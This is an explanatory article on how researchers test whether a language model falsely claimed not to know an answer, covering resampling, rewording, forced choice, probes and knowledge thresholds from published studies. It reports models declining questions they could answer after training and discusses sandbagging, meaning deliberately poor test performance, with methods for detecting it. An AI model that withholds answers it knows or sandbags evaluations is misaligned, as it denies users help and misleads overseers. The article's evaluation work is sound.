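# Evidence that a language model falsely claimed not to know something

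## What has to be shown before "I don't know" counts as false

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to answer questions and to admit ignorance when they would otherwise make something up. That admission can itself be wrong. Researchers have several ways to get a correct answer from a model that has just said it doesn't know, but what a correct answer proves is less obvious than it seems.

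Suppose a user asks a chatbot who wrote *The Living Mountain*, a book about the Cairngorms, and it replies, "I'm sorry, I don't know who wrote that." The user asks the same question in a new conversation, and the chatbot correctly names Nan Shepherd. The first reply may have been a lie, but it's also possible that the second was a lucky guess, or that the model produces the name on some tries and not on others.

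### How a model comes to write "I don't know"

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The software around it then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. The probability of a complete answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. If "Nan" has probability 0.3 as the first token, and "Shepherd" has probability 0.9 after "Nan", the model will write "Nan Shepherd" 27% of the time.

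A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one. The software divides every score by the temperature *T* before converting it to a probability, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling. Suppose the reply to the book question can begin in only three ways: with a disclaimer (probability 0.6), with the right name (0.3) or with one particular wrong name (0.1). At temperature 1, the replies occur at about those rates over many tries. At temperature 0.5, the probability of the disclaimer rises to about 78% and that of the right name falls to about 20%. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so the user gets the disclaimer every time. Whatever information the model holds about Nan Shepherd is the same at all three settings. At temperature 1, two draws from the same distribution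 could produce the pair of replies above.

The model computes the probabilities from the text it is given and its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training that stay the same from one conversation to the next. Activations are the intermediate numbers in this calculation. They differ for every prompt, and a researcher with access to the model can record them. Whatever the model has retained from its training data is in the weights, and the activations reflect how it is using that material in a particular reply. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. Because it changes the weights, a researcher who fine-tunes a model and then questions it is, strictly speaking, questioning a different model.

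Fine-tuning can also produce disclaimers. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on models that decline to answer, describes a method that replaces a model's wrong or uncertain answers with "I don't know" and fine-tunes the model on the result. The survey also cites findings that this kind of training can make models decline questions they should have answered. So a model can disclaim knowledge it has out of a habit learned in training, without any purpose.

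### "I don't know", "I won't say" and "this cannot be answered"

Researchers call any response that withholds an answer an abstention, so the word covers quite different statements. Wen and colleagues group the reasons for abstaining by whether they concern the model's knowledge, human values (the answer might be harmful or private, for example) or the query. In these cases, a model might tell a user "I don't know", "I won't say" or "this cannot be answered", respectively.

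Of the replies "I don't know", "I won't say" and "This cannot be answered", only the first is a claim about the model's own knowledge. A model can know the answer and still say "I won't say", so proof that it knew doesn't make that reply false. "This cannot be answered" is a claim about the question. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much Prednisone to give a dog on a prescription of 5 mg per kilogram, without mentioning the dog's weight. A model that calls this unanswerable is right. If it gave the same reply when asked who wrote *The Living Mountain*, it would be wrong about the book, not about its own knowledge.

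Kirichenko and colleagues built a test with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions to see whether models hold back when they should. They count any response that refrains from answering directly as an abstention, whether it is "I don't know", "I can't answer", a caveat or a partial answer, so their totals can't be read as counts of disclaimers. The wording of a disclaimer also reveals little about why the model gave it. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) examines 44 "I don't know" responses from models trained under different penalties for wrong answers. Some responses cited the effort involved, some cited the difficulty, and one ended in a contradiction halfway through a logic puzzle. The framing was much the same whether the model had avoided an error or had declined a question that models trained under lower penalties often got right.

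### Stored, extractable, reportable, recognised

"The model knew" can mean at least four things, each harder to show than the one before.

An answer is *stored* if the weights carry information about it that nobody could guess from other facts. It is *extractable* if some procedure that uses the model can produce it or pick it out from wrong answers, even if the procedure trains a classifier on the activations or changes the weights. It is *reportable* if the model, with its weights unchanged, would have stated it once a reason to abstain was removed. The model *recognised* that it knew the answer if, when it abstained, it had a usable internal signal that it knew.

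The cleanest evidence that a model can store a fact without being able to extract it comes from an experiment on artificial data. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people, chose each one's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random, and wrote each a six-sentence biography. They trained small models from scratch on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half the people, and tested them on the other half. When each person had a single biography with its sentences in a fixed order, the models memorised the text but scored close to zero on the questions, whatever the model size, training time or fine-tuning settings. Varying the wording and shuffling the sentences raised the score greatly. So did mixing question-and-answer pairs into the original training, which gave 86.6% on people who weren't covered by those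 pairs. After inspecting the activations, Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a model trained on a fact in only one wording ties it to all the preceding words rather than to the person's name.

Every method that started from a question failed to extract those facts, but giving the model the opening of the biography would bring them out. Whether a fact counts as extractable therefore depends on the procedures people have tried, and a new procedure might extract a fact that earlier ones could not. The gap between memorised and extractable knowledge may also be uncommon in practice. A later part of the same series, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), found that most memorised knowledge in its synthetic setting was extractable through fine-tuning, with a noticeable loss only in models filled to the limit of their capacity.

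A correct answer can sometimes be extracted from a real model that does not report it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 questions to three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, asking for facts such as a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a record label or who wrote a book. They drew 1,000 answers to each question at temperature 1. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations and predicts whether a proposed answer is correct. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The researchers then added the true answer to the candidates by hand. On 9% of the questions, the probe scored it above every wrong answer, though the model had not produced it once.

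One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same designation. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo Buses" a probability near zero. Gekhman and colleagues pair correct answers with incorrect ones and measure knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. For this question, it did so in 3 of 8 pairs by the model's own probabilities and in all 8 by the probe's scores. "Volvo Buses" never appeared in the 1,000 samples, though plain "Volvo", which the graders also accepted, did. The study used one phrasing per question, so another prompt might have produced the missing answers. Unless one would have, a researcher with a probe and a list of candidates could get at these facts, but a user asking a question could not.

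"I don't know" does not seem false in such a case. Someone who asks who wrote a book wants to be told, so the disclaimer is false only if the model could give the answer under some reasonable way of asking. Counting it as false whenever the model stores the fact would also have a strange result. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that frontier models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encode 95–98% of the facts it tests, yet fail to recall 26–34% of them directly. By that standard, nearly every "I don't know" about those facts would be false, even where the model would have given a wrong answer had it tried.

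A model can have an answer without showing any sign that it recognizes this. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) collected questions on which models chose an option marked "Unknown", deleted that option and ran the questions again. The models then got about 66% right, where random choice would give 50%. When asked why they had abstained, the same models blamed the question in 94.6–100% of cases, describing questions as unanswerable that they had been fairly able to answer. The paper calls this an "introspective gap". The result is a good illustration but weaker as proof, because a model's later account of itself may be inaccurate, and the model could have had a signal that it knew the answer but not used it.

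A false disclaimer is a lie only if the model recognizes that it knows the answer, though not everyone draws the line there. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false, and explicitly do not require the model's computation to represent the falsehood at the time. On their definition, a model that generally knows the capital of France but names the wrong city when confused has lied. They chose this definition for a practical reason, which is that it covers exactly the false statements that an overseer could in principle catch with access to the model alone. It works well enough for statements about the world, but "I don't know who wrote it" is a statement about the model. To believe that statement is false, the model must somehow register that it knows Nan Shepherd wrote the book.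 One possible signal is a level of confidence that steers the choice between answering and abstaining, which *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tests for. Without any such signal, a model that disclaims an answer it could report is mistaken about itself, which is a different fault from lying.

### What "could have reported" means

Reportability is the counterfactual claim that a model that said "I don't know" would have answered if something had been different. Here, the weights must stay the same, but the prompt may change or the software may draw a fresh sample, provided the change adds no information about the answer. A rough check for added information is to show the old and new prompts to a person who does not know the answer and has no access to the model. If the new prompt helps that person guess the answer, it has added information.

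A correct answer clearly counts if it comes from a fresh sample of the same prompt, a plain rewording, a version without an instruction to be cautious, or a version with a note that wrong answers carry no penalty. It doesn't count if the model used a web search, or if the prompt contained the name or narrowed the field, as "Who was the Scottish woman who wrote *The Living Mountain*?" does. The answer must also come from the same weights. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, the models that often answered correctly where a more cautious one abstained had been trained differently, so their answers are at most a hint about what the cautious model could have said.

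Other changes are open to dispute:

- Listing possible answers removes the option to abstain, but it also puts the correct answer on the page.
- Example questions with their answers may only show the model that it should answer, or they may teach it something about the topic.
- A demand for a best guess takes away a reason to abstain and invites guessing in the same breath.
- Letting the model reason at length before it answers brings in nothing from outside, so by the definition it qualifies. The objection is that the model may work out an answer it did not previously hold. A lot hangs on this one: in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, thinking cuts the share of facts that frontier models fail to recall to 11–12%.

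Fine-tuning fails the test because it changes the weights, even when the training examples are unrelated to the question. But it can still be informative. Wang and colleagues point out that if a model answers more truthfully after training on unrelated examples of honesty, it cannot have learned the facts in those answers from that training.

The evidence also needs a threshold for how often the model gives the right answer, though the exact figure is a matter of choice. At temperature 1 every string of tokens has some probability, so if a single success in a million tries were enough, every answer would be reportable. In two of their experiments, Wang and colleagues count a model as knowing the answer if it gets the question right in at least 75% of 20 samples when nothing pushes it to answer falsely.

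### Two hypotheses

Back to Nan Shepherd. The useful question about the second reply is how probable it was if the model had a reportable answer all along, and how probable it was if it did not. The ratio of the two probabilities measures the strength of the evidence:

$$\frac{P(\text{knew} \mid \text{result})}{P(\text{did not} \mid \text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{knew})}{P(\text{did not})} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{knew})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{did not})}$$

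Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten disclaimers on questions like this hides an answer the model could report. A model that has the answer names Shepherd in a new conversation half the time, while a model that lacks it does so 2% of the time by guessing from what else it knows about Scottish nature writing. The ratio is 25, so if the model names Shepherd, the odds that it knew rise from 1 to 9 to 25 to 9, or about 74%. A correct answer would be much weaker evidence if the user had offered two names and the model had picked the right one. A model that knew would nearly always pick correctly, but one that didn't would still do so half the time, so the ratio would be only about 2 and the probability that the model knew would be about 18%.

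If the user asks ten more times and gets ten more disclaimers, that is strong evidence against the possibility that the model knows the name and produces it on half its tries. But it is no evidence against the possibility that the model knows the name and always withholds it, since such a model would also give ten disclaimers.

The comparison also depends on what "knew" means. A probe that picks out Nan Shepherd from a list of candidates may be excellent evidence that the model stores the name. But the probe could succeed about as often on a model that can never produce the name as on one that would give it at the next request. In that case, the likelihood ratio for whether the disclaimer was false is close to 1, and the result barely changes the odds.

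## Correct answers when the question is asked again

The simplest way to check a model's claim not to know something is to ask again and see whether it answers correctly. A researcher can repeat the exact prompt, which is called resampling, or reword it. Anyone who can use the chatbot can do this, and because the weights are the same, a correct answer is direct evidence about whether the model could have reported the fact the first time.

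### What three right answers in twenty are worth

To resample, the researcher copies the whole prompt, including any developer instructions that precede the user's text, and starts a fresh conversation for each try at the same temperature. The model therefore computes the same probabilities every time, and only the random draws differ. The researcher then sorts the replies into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Asking "Are you sure?" after the model says it doesn't know is a different test, because the model's disclaimer is then part of its input and the follow-up encourages a guess.

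Say that 3 replies in 20 name Nan Shepherd as the author of *The Living Mountain*. The figure to compare this with is the guess baseline, the success rate of a respondent that lacks the specific fact but uses everything else it knows. Keep the 2% from the earlier example. If every reply were an independent guess with a 2% chance of being right, the probability of three or more successes would be

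$$P(X \ge 3) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.02^k\, 0.98^{20-k} \approx 1 - (0.668 + 0.272 + 0.053) \approx 0.007$$

or about 0.7%. That looks like strong evidence of knowledge, but it's much weaker than it looks.

The 2% is an average over many questions and may not hold for this one. All 20 replies come from the same model, and a model that lacks a fact is still more likely to make some guesses than others. Suppose that on every question of this kind, it gives one particular guess on 15% of tries. If that guess is right on 2 questions in 15, and the model never answers the others correctly, its average is 2%. On the questions where the guess is right, three or more of the 20 replies will be correct about 60% of the time. Across all the questions, the probability is therefore about 8%, eleven times the first figure, even though the model knew none of the answers.

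The problem would be worse with a model that always makes the same guess on a given question. If that guess is right on 2% of questions, the model scores 20 out of 20 on those questions. Extra samples measure more precisely how often the model gives an answer, but they don't show why it gives that answer.

Language models do tend to choose one option more often than others when they are guessing. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public. They asked multiple-choice questions about events that took place after the models' release, so the models could not have read about them, and collected 11 answers to each question. On news events taken from Wikipedia, the smallest model's most frequent choice made up 77% of its answers on average. If it had picked at random among four options, that share would have been roughly 40%.

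The baseline therefore has to come from many questions. A researcher could collect a few hundred of the same kind whose answers the model cannot have learned, such as who wrote a book that came out after its training, and draw 20 replies to each. The researcher would then compare the share of *questions* with three or more right answers with the Shepherd result. The match will never be perfect, since a new book's author may be easier or harder to guess than an old book's.

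How the researcher found the case also matters. If the 8% figure holds, someone who resamples 1,000 disclaimers will find about 80 with three or more right answers, even if the model knew none of the answers. Any one of those 80, shown alone, would look like a false claim of ignorance.

### How sure a model should be before it answers

Even if correct answers are more frequent than the baseline and the model retains some trace of Shepherd's name, it would still be right only 15% of the time. It is therefore unclear whether "I don't know" was false.

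One way to approach this is to put a price on mistakes. Give a respondent 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer, where λ is the penalty. If its chance of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* − λ(1 − *p*) on average. It should answer only when that is more than the 0 it would get for abstaining, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the respondent should always guess. If a wrong answer loses one point (λ = 1), it should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and at λ = 10 only when it is more than 91% likely. A respondent with a 15% chance of being right improves its expected score by guessing only if a wrong answer loses less than about 0.18 points. A model with that chance can truthfully say "I don't know", as a person might about a name they half remember.

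The formula identifies when abstaining is sensible, which is not quite the same as when a disclaimer is true. At λ = 10, a model with an 85% chance of being right should abstain. It could accurately say "I'm not certain", but "I don't know" seems too strong.

What 3 correct answers out of 20 show depends on the other 17 replies. If all 17 gave wrong names, the model is right 15% of the time. If they were all disclaimers, it was right every time it answered, and the 15% measures how often it answered. Three out of three is a small sample, but it fits a model that has learned the name and usually withholds it. A report of "3 out of 20" that omits the number of wrong answers leaves out the most useful part of the result.

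*Honesty over Accuracy* builds this scoring rule into training. Its method, Reinforced Hesitation, trains copies of a small model by reinforcement learning, each with a different λ. In reinforcement learning, software scores a model's replies and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. The paper then measures how well the copy trained with no penalty, which almost never abstains, does on the problems that the cautious copies decline.

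On hard competition mathematics, the copy trained with λ = 1 abstained at least half the time on 154 problems. The no-penalty copy got 33.6% of its attempts at those problems right, compared with 88.5% over the whole set. With λ = 10, the number of such problems rose to 878, and the no-penalty copy was right 75.2% of the time on them. Both figures are below the corresponding thresholds of 50% and 91%, so on average the cautious copies were right to abstain under the penalties they were trained with. But the 75.2% average could come from problems that are all fairly hard, or from a mixture in which three quarters are easy and the rest are too hard for the model to solve. If it is a mixture, most of the abstentions would be unnecessary.

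The paper also looks at individual logic puzzles about an island where everyone either always lies or always tells the truth. On five of them, the no-penalty copy was right on 86–100% of attempts, while the λ = 10 copy abstained on 69–100%. The no-penalty copy's success rates on two of the five were 86% and 88%, below the 91% threshold. Its success rates on the other three were at least 98%, so the λ = 10 copy looks too cautious on those puzzles even by its own scoring.

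One of those three puzzles had seven islanders. The λ = 10 copy solved it on 28% of tries, disclaimed on the other 72%, and never gave a wrong answer. A blind guess would succeed once in 128 tries. This is better evidence than a comparison between copies, because the weights are the same throughout, and it leaves little doubt that the model could reach the answer. But the disclaimers may still have been true when the model wrote them. In the paper's printed example, the reasoning matches that of a successful solution but stops just short of the end. A model that gives up at that point doesn't yet have the answer, even if it could have found it with another paragraph. Recalling who wrote a book usually takes less reasoning, so the puzzles are an imperfect guide to disclaimers about facts.

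*Honesty over Accuracy* also tested resampling on a larger scale. Whenever the λ = 1 copy abstained on a puzzle, the software asked it again, up to 64 tries in all, and kept the first real answer. Abstentions fell from 19.5% of puzzles to 0.5%, and correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, so about four in five of the answers that replaced abstentions were correct. The copy's first-try answers were right about 95% of the time, which suggests that it did abstain on the harder puzzles, but it could solve many of them.

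Telling a model that mistakes carry no penalty may not have the same effect, because stated penalties may have little influence on whether a model answers. In the paper, 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi-K2, almost never abstained on school mathematics problems, even when told they would lose anything from 1 to 100 points for a wrong answer. A model that still says it doesn't know after being promised no penalty could therefore have the answer.

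### Rules for calling a fact "known"

To count false disclaimers, a researcher needs a rule for which facts the model knows, and published rules differ a great deal.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, used a generous one. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google model of the time, each question with ten different prompts. For each prompt they took one answer at temperature 0 and 16 at temperature 0.5, which makes 170 answers per question. They then sorted the facts into four categories:

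- HighlyKnown, if all ten answers at temperature 0 were right (24% of questions).
- MaybeKnown, if some of those ten were right (23%).
- WeaklyKnown, if none of the ten were right but at least one of the warmer samples was (17%).
- Unknown, if all 170 answers were wrong (36%).

One right answer in 170 is enough to keep a fact out of the last category. Gekhman and colleagues reason that a model that can produce the answer must have some association with the fact. Their own example of a WeaklyKnown fact shows why this reasoning is weak. Asked what kind of work Scott McGrew does, the model answered "film director", "actor" and "musician" before it gave the correct answer, "journalist". A model that had no information about him could have given the same list.

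To check the categories, they tested the model after fine-tuning it on other questions. It got at most 3.2% of the Unknown facts right, and between 6.5% and 17.2% of the WeaklyKnown ones, depending on the training. So the WeaklyKnown category probably includes both facts the model faintly remembers and some lucky guesses. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) sorts its questions into the same four categories.

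If PaLM 2-S had answered "I don't know" to every question in the set, the share of false disclaimers would depend on how knowing a fact is defined. The share would be 64% if one right answer in 170 were enough, 47% if at least one of the ten answers at temperature 0 had to be right, and 24% if all ten had to be right.

In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) drew ten answers to each trivia question from Llama 2 7B, a small chatbot from Meta, and counted a fact as known only if all ten were right. By that rule, the model knew 45% of the test questions. They then fine-tuned it to answer the questions it knew and to decline the rest by saying that it didn't know the answer. The new model correctly declined 46.2% of the test questions by their rule, but it also declined another 19.2% that the original model had got right all ten times. About 29% of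 its disclaimers were therefore false by this strict standard. A laxer rule could only raise that share, since it would also count questions that the original model had got right nine times in ten. However, fine-tuning changed the model's weights after the knowledge test and may have disturbed some of the facts it had known.

Cheng and colleagues also report that a stricter rule makes the fine-tuned model more truthful. Some of that gain may come from the scoring, because under a stricter rule more questions count as unknown, so a refusal counts as correct more often.

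Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, test whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. To establish what a model believes, they ask it about the same claim three times without pressure, and they add two indirect questions for yes-or-no claims. If the replies disagree with each other or show no knowledge, they record that the model has no belief and don't count its answer under pressure as a lie.

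Under the MASK rule, a belief need not be true, so a model that consistently gives the wrong author would count as having a belief to hide, even though it doesn't know who wrote the book. The benchmark also counts only explicit falsehoods about the claim in question as lies. Evasive replies are classified separately, so a model that answers every awkward question with "I don't know" would be recorded as never lying. The consistency check is useful for testing disclaimers, but the benchmark's honesty scores reveal little about false ones.

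The table shows how likely each rule is to classify a fact as known, given how often the model answers correctly. It includes Wang and colleagues' rule from the previous section. The calculations assume that each sample has the same independent chance of being correct, and they simplify the MASK check to three matching correct answers.

| Rule | Right 2% of the time | 15% | 50% | 85% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
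| At least 1 right in 170 (Gekhman and colleagues) | 97% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| All 3 right (Ren and colleagues, simplified) | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 13% | 61% | 86% |
| At least 15 right in 20 (Wang and colleagues) | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 2% | 93% | over 99% |
| All 10 right (Cheng and colleagues) | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 20% | 60% |

The first rule would count nearly everything as known, even a fact that the model gets right by luck one time in fifty. The last would miss two in five of the facts that the model gets right 95% of the time. A rule like that of Wang and colleagues seems the most sensible of the four for claiming that a disclaimer was false, because it allows an occasional wrong answer but excludes facts that the model gets right only half the time. The first rule is better suited to finding facts that a model almost certainly can't report.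 It can still miss something, such as the answers in *Inside-Out* that a probe ranked first although they never appeared in 1,000 samples.

Grading also introduces errors. Cheng and colleagues counted a reply as right if the correct answer appeared anywhere in it, a method that agrees with human graders about 90% of the time on their trivia questions. Because a guess would be right only 2% of the time, even a few wrongly accepted replies could be mistaken for knowledge. A person should therefore check the three replies graded as naming Nan Shepherd.

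### Changing the words

Rephrasing a question can turn up answers that resampling misses, because new text changes the model's probabilities even when the weights and temperature stay the same. A model that responds "I don't know" to one wording in 20 out of 20 tries may reliably answer another. If the new wording adds no information about the answer, the model could have given it all along.

The simplest way to ask again is to reword the question neutrally, such as "Who is the author of *The Living Mountain*?" instead of "Who wrote *The Living Mountain*?" Gekhman and colleagues have some evidence that varying the prompt helps. When they used fewer than ten prompts per question, the facts they labelled Unknown included more that the model later got right. They varied the example questions in the prompt but not the wording of the question itself, so this supports rephrasing only indirectly.

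Trying more wordings also makes a lucky correct answer more likely. If each of ten wordings had an independent 2% chance of being answered correctly by luck, there would be about an 18% chance of at least one correct answer. A researcher who tries ten wordings and reports the best one therefore has to do the same with the baseline questions. It's safer to fix the list of wordings in advance and report the results for all of them.

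A second kind of rewording changes the style of the question. To test for sandbagging, which means doing badly on a test on purpose, the researcher writes each question once as an exam item and once as a casual message with loose spelling and punctuation. If the model claims not to know the answer in the exam version but gives it in the casual one, it was able to report the answer, but this doesn't prove that it was sandbagging. Training may have made the model careful with formal or medical-sounding questions in general, or the exam version may be harder to follow. To check, the researcher can give both versions to a similar model that has no reason to hide anything. If that model shows the same gap, the wording explains it. The researcher also has to keep disclaimers in the count, because some evaluations drop refusals before calculating accuracy, which would remove the replies being studied.

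The third kind narrows the possible answers, as in "Which Aberdeen lecturer wrote *The Living Mountain*?" If this wording raises the chance of a correct guess from 2% to 20%, and a model that knows the answer still gives it half the time, the likelihood ratio for a correct answer drops from 25 to 2.5. With the same starting odds as before, a correct reply raises the probability that the model knows the answer to about 22% instead of 74%.

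The question "It was Nan Shepherd, wasn't it?" supplies the answer, so it tests only whether the model agrees. A prompt can also leak more subtly, by claiming that new evidence supports some view. Ren and colleagues avoid such prompts because they can change what the model believes before anyone has measured it. To check many rewordings for leaks, a researcher can replace the uninformed person in the earlier test with an older model whose training ended before the fact existed.

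### Looking in the training data

All of these tests leave it uncertain whether a right answer came from memory or luck. With an open model like OLMo 2, a researcher can search the training data. Ye and colleagues sort answers by whether the fact was in that data and whether the model got it right. A wrong answer about a fact in the data means the model failed to store or recall it. If the model is right about a fact not found in the data, it must have guessed, inferred the answer or learned it from a source that the search missed.

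To find facts the models might barely remember, the researchers searched the training text for names of people, places and other things that appear exactly once. They then had another model write multiple-choice questions from the passages containing those names. The smallest OLMo 2 model scored 54% on these questions and the largest scored 68%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the models seem to remember a good deal from a single mention.

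The results on questions about later events weaken that conclusion. The same two models, which had not read about the events, scored 48% and 61% on the Wikipedia news questions and 25% and 42% on RealTime QA, an existing set of news questions. Their lead on the single-mention facts is therefore either 6–8 points or 26–29 points, depending on which set is the baseline for guessing. Neither set is a proper match for the single-mention questions, because the news questions differ in subject and difficulty, and knowledge from before the cutoff may be enough to answer some of them. But both sets show that a model can do far better than chance on facts it never read, especially when it is given answer options.

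For their main results, Ye and colleagues dropped any news question that one of three OLMo 2 models had answered correctly even once in 11 tries without answer options. This guards against facts that had entered the training data early, but it also removes lucky guesses, which a guess baseline has to include. On the Wikipedia questions, the filter lowers the largest model's score from 61% to 44%. The unfiltered figures in *LUMOS* are therefore the ones suited to a guess baseline.

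The same approach would work for disclaimers, though Ye and colleagues didn't try it. Their prompts required a letter as the answer, so the model couldn't reply "I don't know". A researcher could collect disclaimed questions, split them by whether the fact appears in the training text, and draw 20 new replies to each. Suppose at least three of the 20 replies are right for 30% of the questions about facts in the text and for 8% of matched questions about facts that aren't. Guessing would then account for 8 of the 30 points and memory for most of the rest. For any single question, such as the one about Nan Shepherd, the odds would be nearly three to one that the right answers came from memory.

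Searching the training text also has limits. Ye and colleagues matched exact strings, so they could miss a fact that was worded differently or that used another spelling of a name. A match shows only that the fact was in the text, and a model can be trained on a sentence once and retain nothing of it. Few developers release their training data, so for most commercial chatbots outsiders can't run the search and have to rely on questions about events after the training cutoff.

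## Forced choice after an abstention

A model can still abstain however a researcher rewords a question, but a forced-choice test doesn't allow this. The researcher collects the questions on which the model abstained, asks them again with a fixed set of answers that doesn't include "unknown", and compares the model's score with the score expected from guessing. With two options, guessing gets about half the questions right, so a model that does much better than that must have had some information that helped it choose.

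A model that beats chance after abstaining may still not know the answer. The OLMo 2 results showed that a model can do far better than blind guessing on questions about events it has never read about. Listing the options also turns recall into recognition, so a model that picks Nan Shepherd over Muriel Spark may be unable to produce Shepherd's name without the list. True-or-false questions avoid this second problem because their options are always the same and don't reveal any names.

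### Taking away "Unknown"

*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* applies the test to logic problems, in which the model is given some facts and must decide whether a conclusion is true or false. The researchers took 500 problems from FLD, a set of artificial puzzles, and 500 from FOLIO, whose premises are in everyday language. Half the conclusions in each sample are true and half are false. The researchers tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, which a partner company hosted on its own machines. They warn that these models performed very differently from the public versions, so the results may not hold for the public versions.

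The models got about 79% of the problems right when they could answer only "True" or "False". Adding "Unknown" as a third option cut their accuracy by an average of 19.8 percentage points. They chose it on 34.5% of the problems, all of which had a definite answer. GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy on FLD fell the most, from 61.9% to 23.2%. The models abstained more often on problems that needed more steps, but the abstention rate could exceed 20% even on problems with one to three steps.

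The researchers then replaced "Unknown" with an irrelevant word, either "Triangular" or "Cerulean". The models chose the irrelevant word nearly as often as "Unknown", with a difference of at most 6.2 points. One model explained that it would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". The researchers conclude that the presence of an extra option triggers the abstentions, whatever the option is called. But the prompts allow another explanation. Only the option's name had changed, so on FLD the models still had to decide whether the conclusion was true, false or undetermined. A model that judged a conclusion undetermined could give that answer only by choosing the irrelevant word.

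The wording may also explain why the effect was much smaller on other questions. When the researchers added "Unknown" to four sets of multiple-choice questions, the instructions didn't mention undetermined answers, and accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. Three of those sets, on science, medicine and general academic subjects, depend heavily on remembered facts, and the models chose "Unknown" on at most 2.5% of the questions in each. A question about who wrote a book is more like these than like a logic puzzle, so the paper is poor evidence that an "Unknown" option makes models disclaim facts they know.

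### How many of the right answers were guesses

The researchers continued the same conversations to see whether the models could have solved the true-or-false problems they had abstained on. They told each model that the problem could be reasoned out, asked it to pay more attention, and required it to answer "True" or "False". The models got 66.1% right.

Some of those right answers must have been luck. Suppose the model knows the answer to a share α of the problems and tosses a coin on the rest. Then

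$$\alpha + \frac{1-\alpha}{2} = 0.661 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \alpha = 2 \times 0.661 - 1 \approx 0.32$$

Out of every 100 abstentions, the model would have known 32 answers, guessed 34 correctly and guessed 34 wrongly. The total doesn't show which 32 it knew. Even when the model gets a particular problem right, the chance that it knew the answer is 32 in 66, slightly less than half. The result is strong evidence that the model knew the answer in some of the cases where it abstained, but weak evidence that it knew the answer in any particular case.

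Accuracy also varied widely across the six combinations of model and problem set, from 52.5% to 83.4%, which corresponds to a known share of between 5% and 67%. The lowest accuracy, which random guessing could easily have produced, came from GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, the combination with by far the most abstentions.

The paper calls the 32% a strict lower bound, but it isn't one. The calculation assumes that the model is either certain of an answer or has no idea. A model with a 66% chance on every problem would get the same total without being sure of any of them. The coin toss is also only an assumption. If guesses succeed at a rate *g*, the formula becomes

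$$\alpha = \frac{P - g}{1 - g}$$

where *P* is the accuracy under forced choice. Raising *g* from 50% to 55% lowers the known share from 32% to about 25%.

Guessing could well beat 50% on the problems where the models abstained. The full sets contain equal numbers of true and false conclusions, but these problems may not. If more of their conclusions are false, a model that answers "False" whenever it fails to prove a conclusion will score above 50%. One of the paper's examples fits this pattern. GPT-5.4-nano had to judge whether Jack "is a thing and an iPhone". It wrote that the premises didn't force this and answered "Uncertain". When forced to choose, it correctly answered "False". But its first attempt never worked out that Jack must be human and so can't be a phone, which is what makes the conclusion false. It could have got the answer by treating "not proven" as "false". A researcher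 can catch this habit by asking about each conclusion and its negation, since a model that answers "False" to both can't know the answer.

A logic problem contains everything needed to solve it, so a model has to work out the answer rather than recall it, and a model that abstained may have stopped reasoning too early. The follow-up message gave it a second attempt and ruled out "undetermined". A right answer then shows that the model could solve the problem when pressed, but it may not have had the solution when it wrote "Unknown".

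The paper's totals suggest that the extra push made a difference. The models' accuracy fell by 19.8 points when they abstained on 34.5% of the problems. If their accuracy on the other problems stayed about the same, they had answered roughly 57% of the abstained ones correctly in the original run, when "Unknown" wasn't available. After correcting for guessing, that would mean they knew the answers to about 15% of the abstained problems, half the paper's figure. This is only a rough check, because the answers to the other problems may have changed too.

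Resampling would have missed most of these cases, because the models chose "Unknown" again in all three further draws on about two thirds of the problems where they had abstained.

### Looking for the answer behind "Unknown"

The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, so the researchers checked whether it contained the missing answers. They used a separate classifier to judge whether each piece of reasoning supported the conclusion, contradicted it or did neither. Across all the problems, offering "Unknown" raised the share of cases where the classifier failed to find the right answer from 34.4% to 37.0%, a small rise compared with the fall in the models' accuracy. The researchers take this as a sign that the reasoning stays intact and that something overrides it at the end.

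The abstained problems alone don't support that reading. The reasoning pointed to the right answer in 40.6% of them and the wrong one in 37.4%, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. The paper's appendix acknowledges this and doesn't claim that an answer can be recovered from every abstention.

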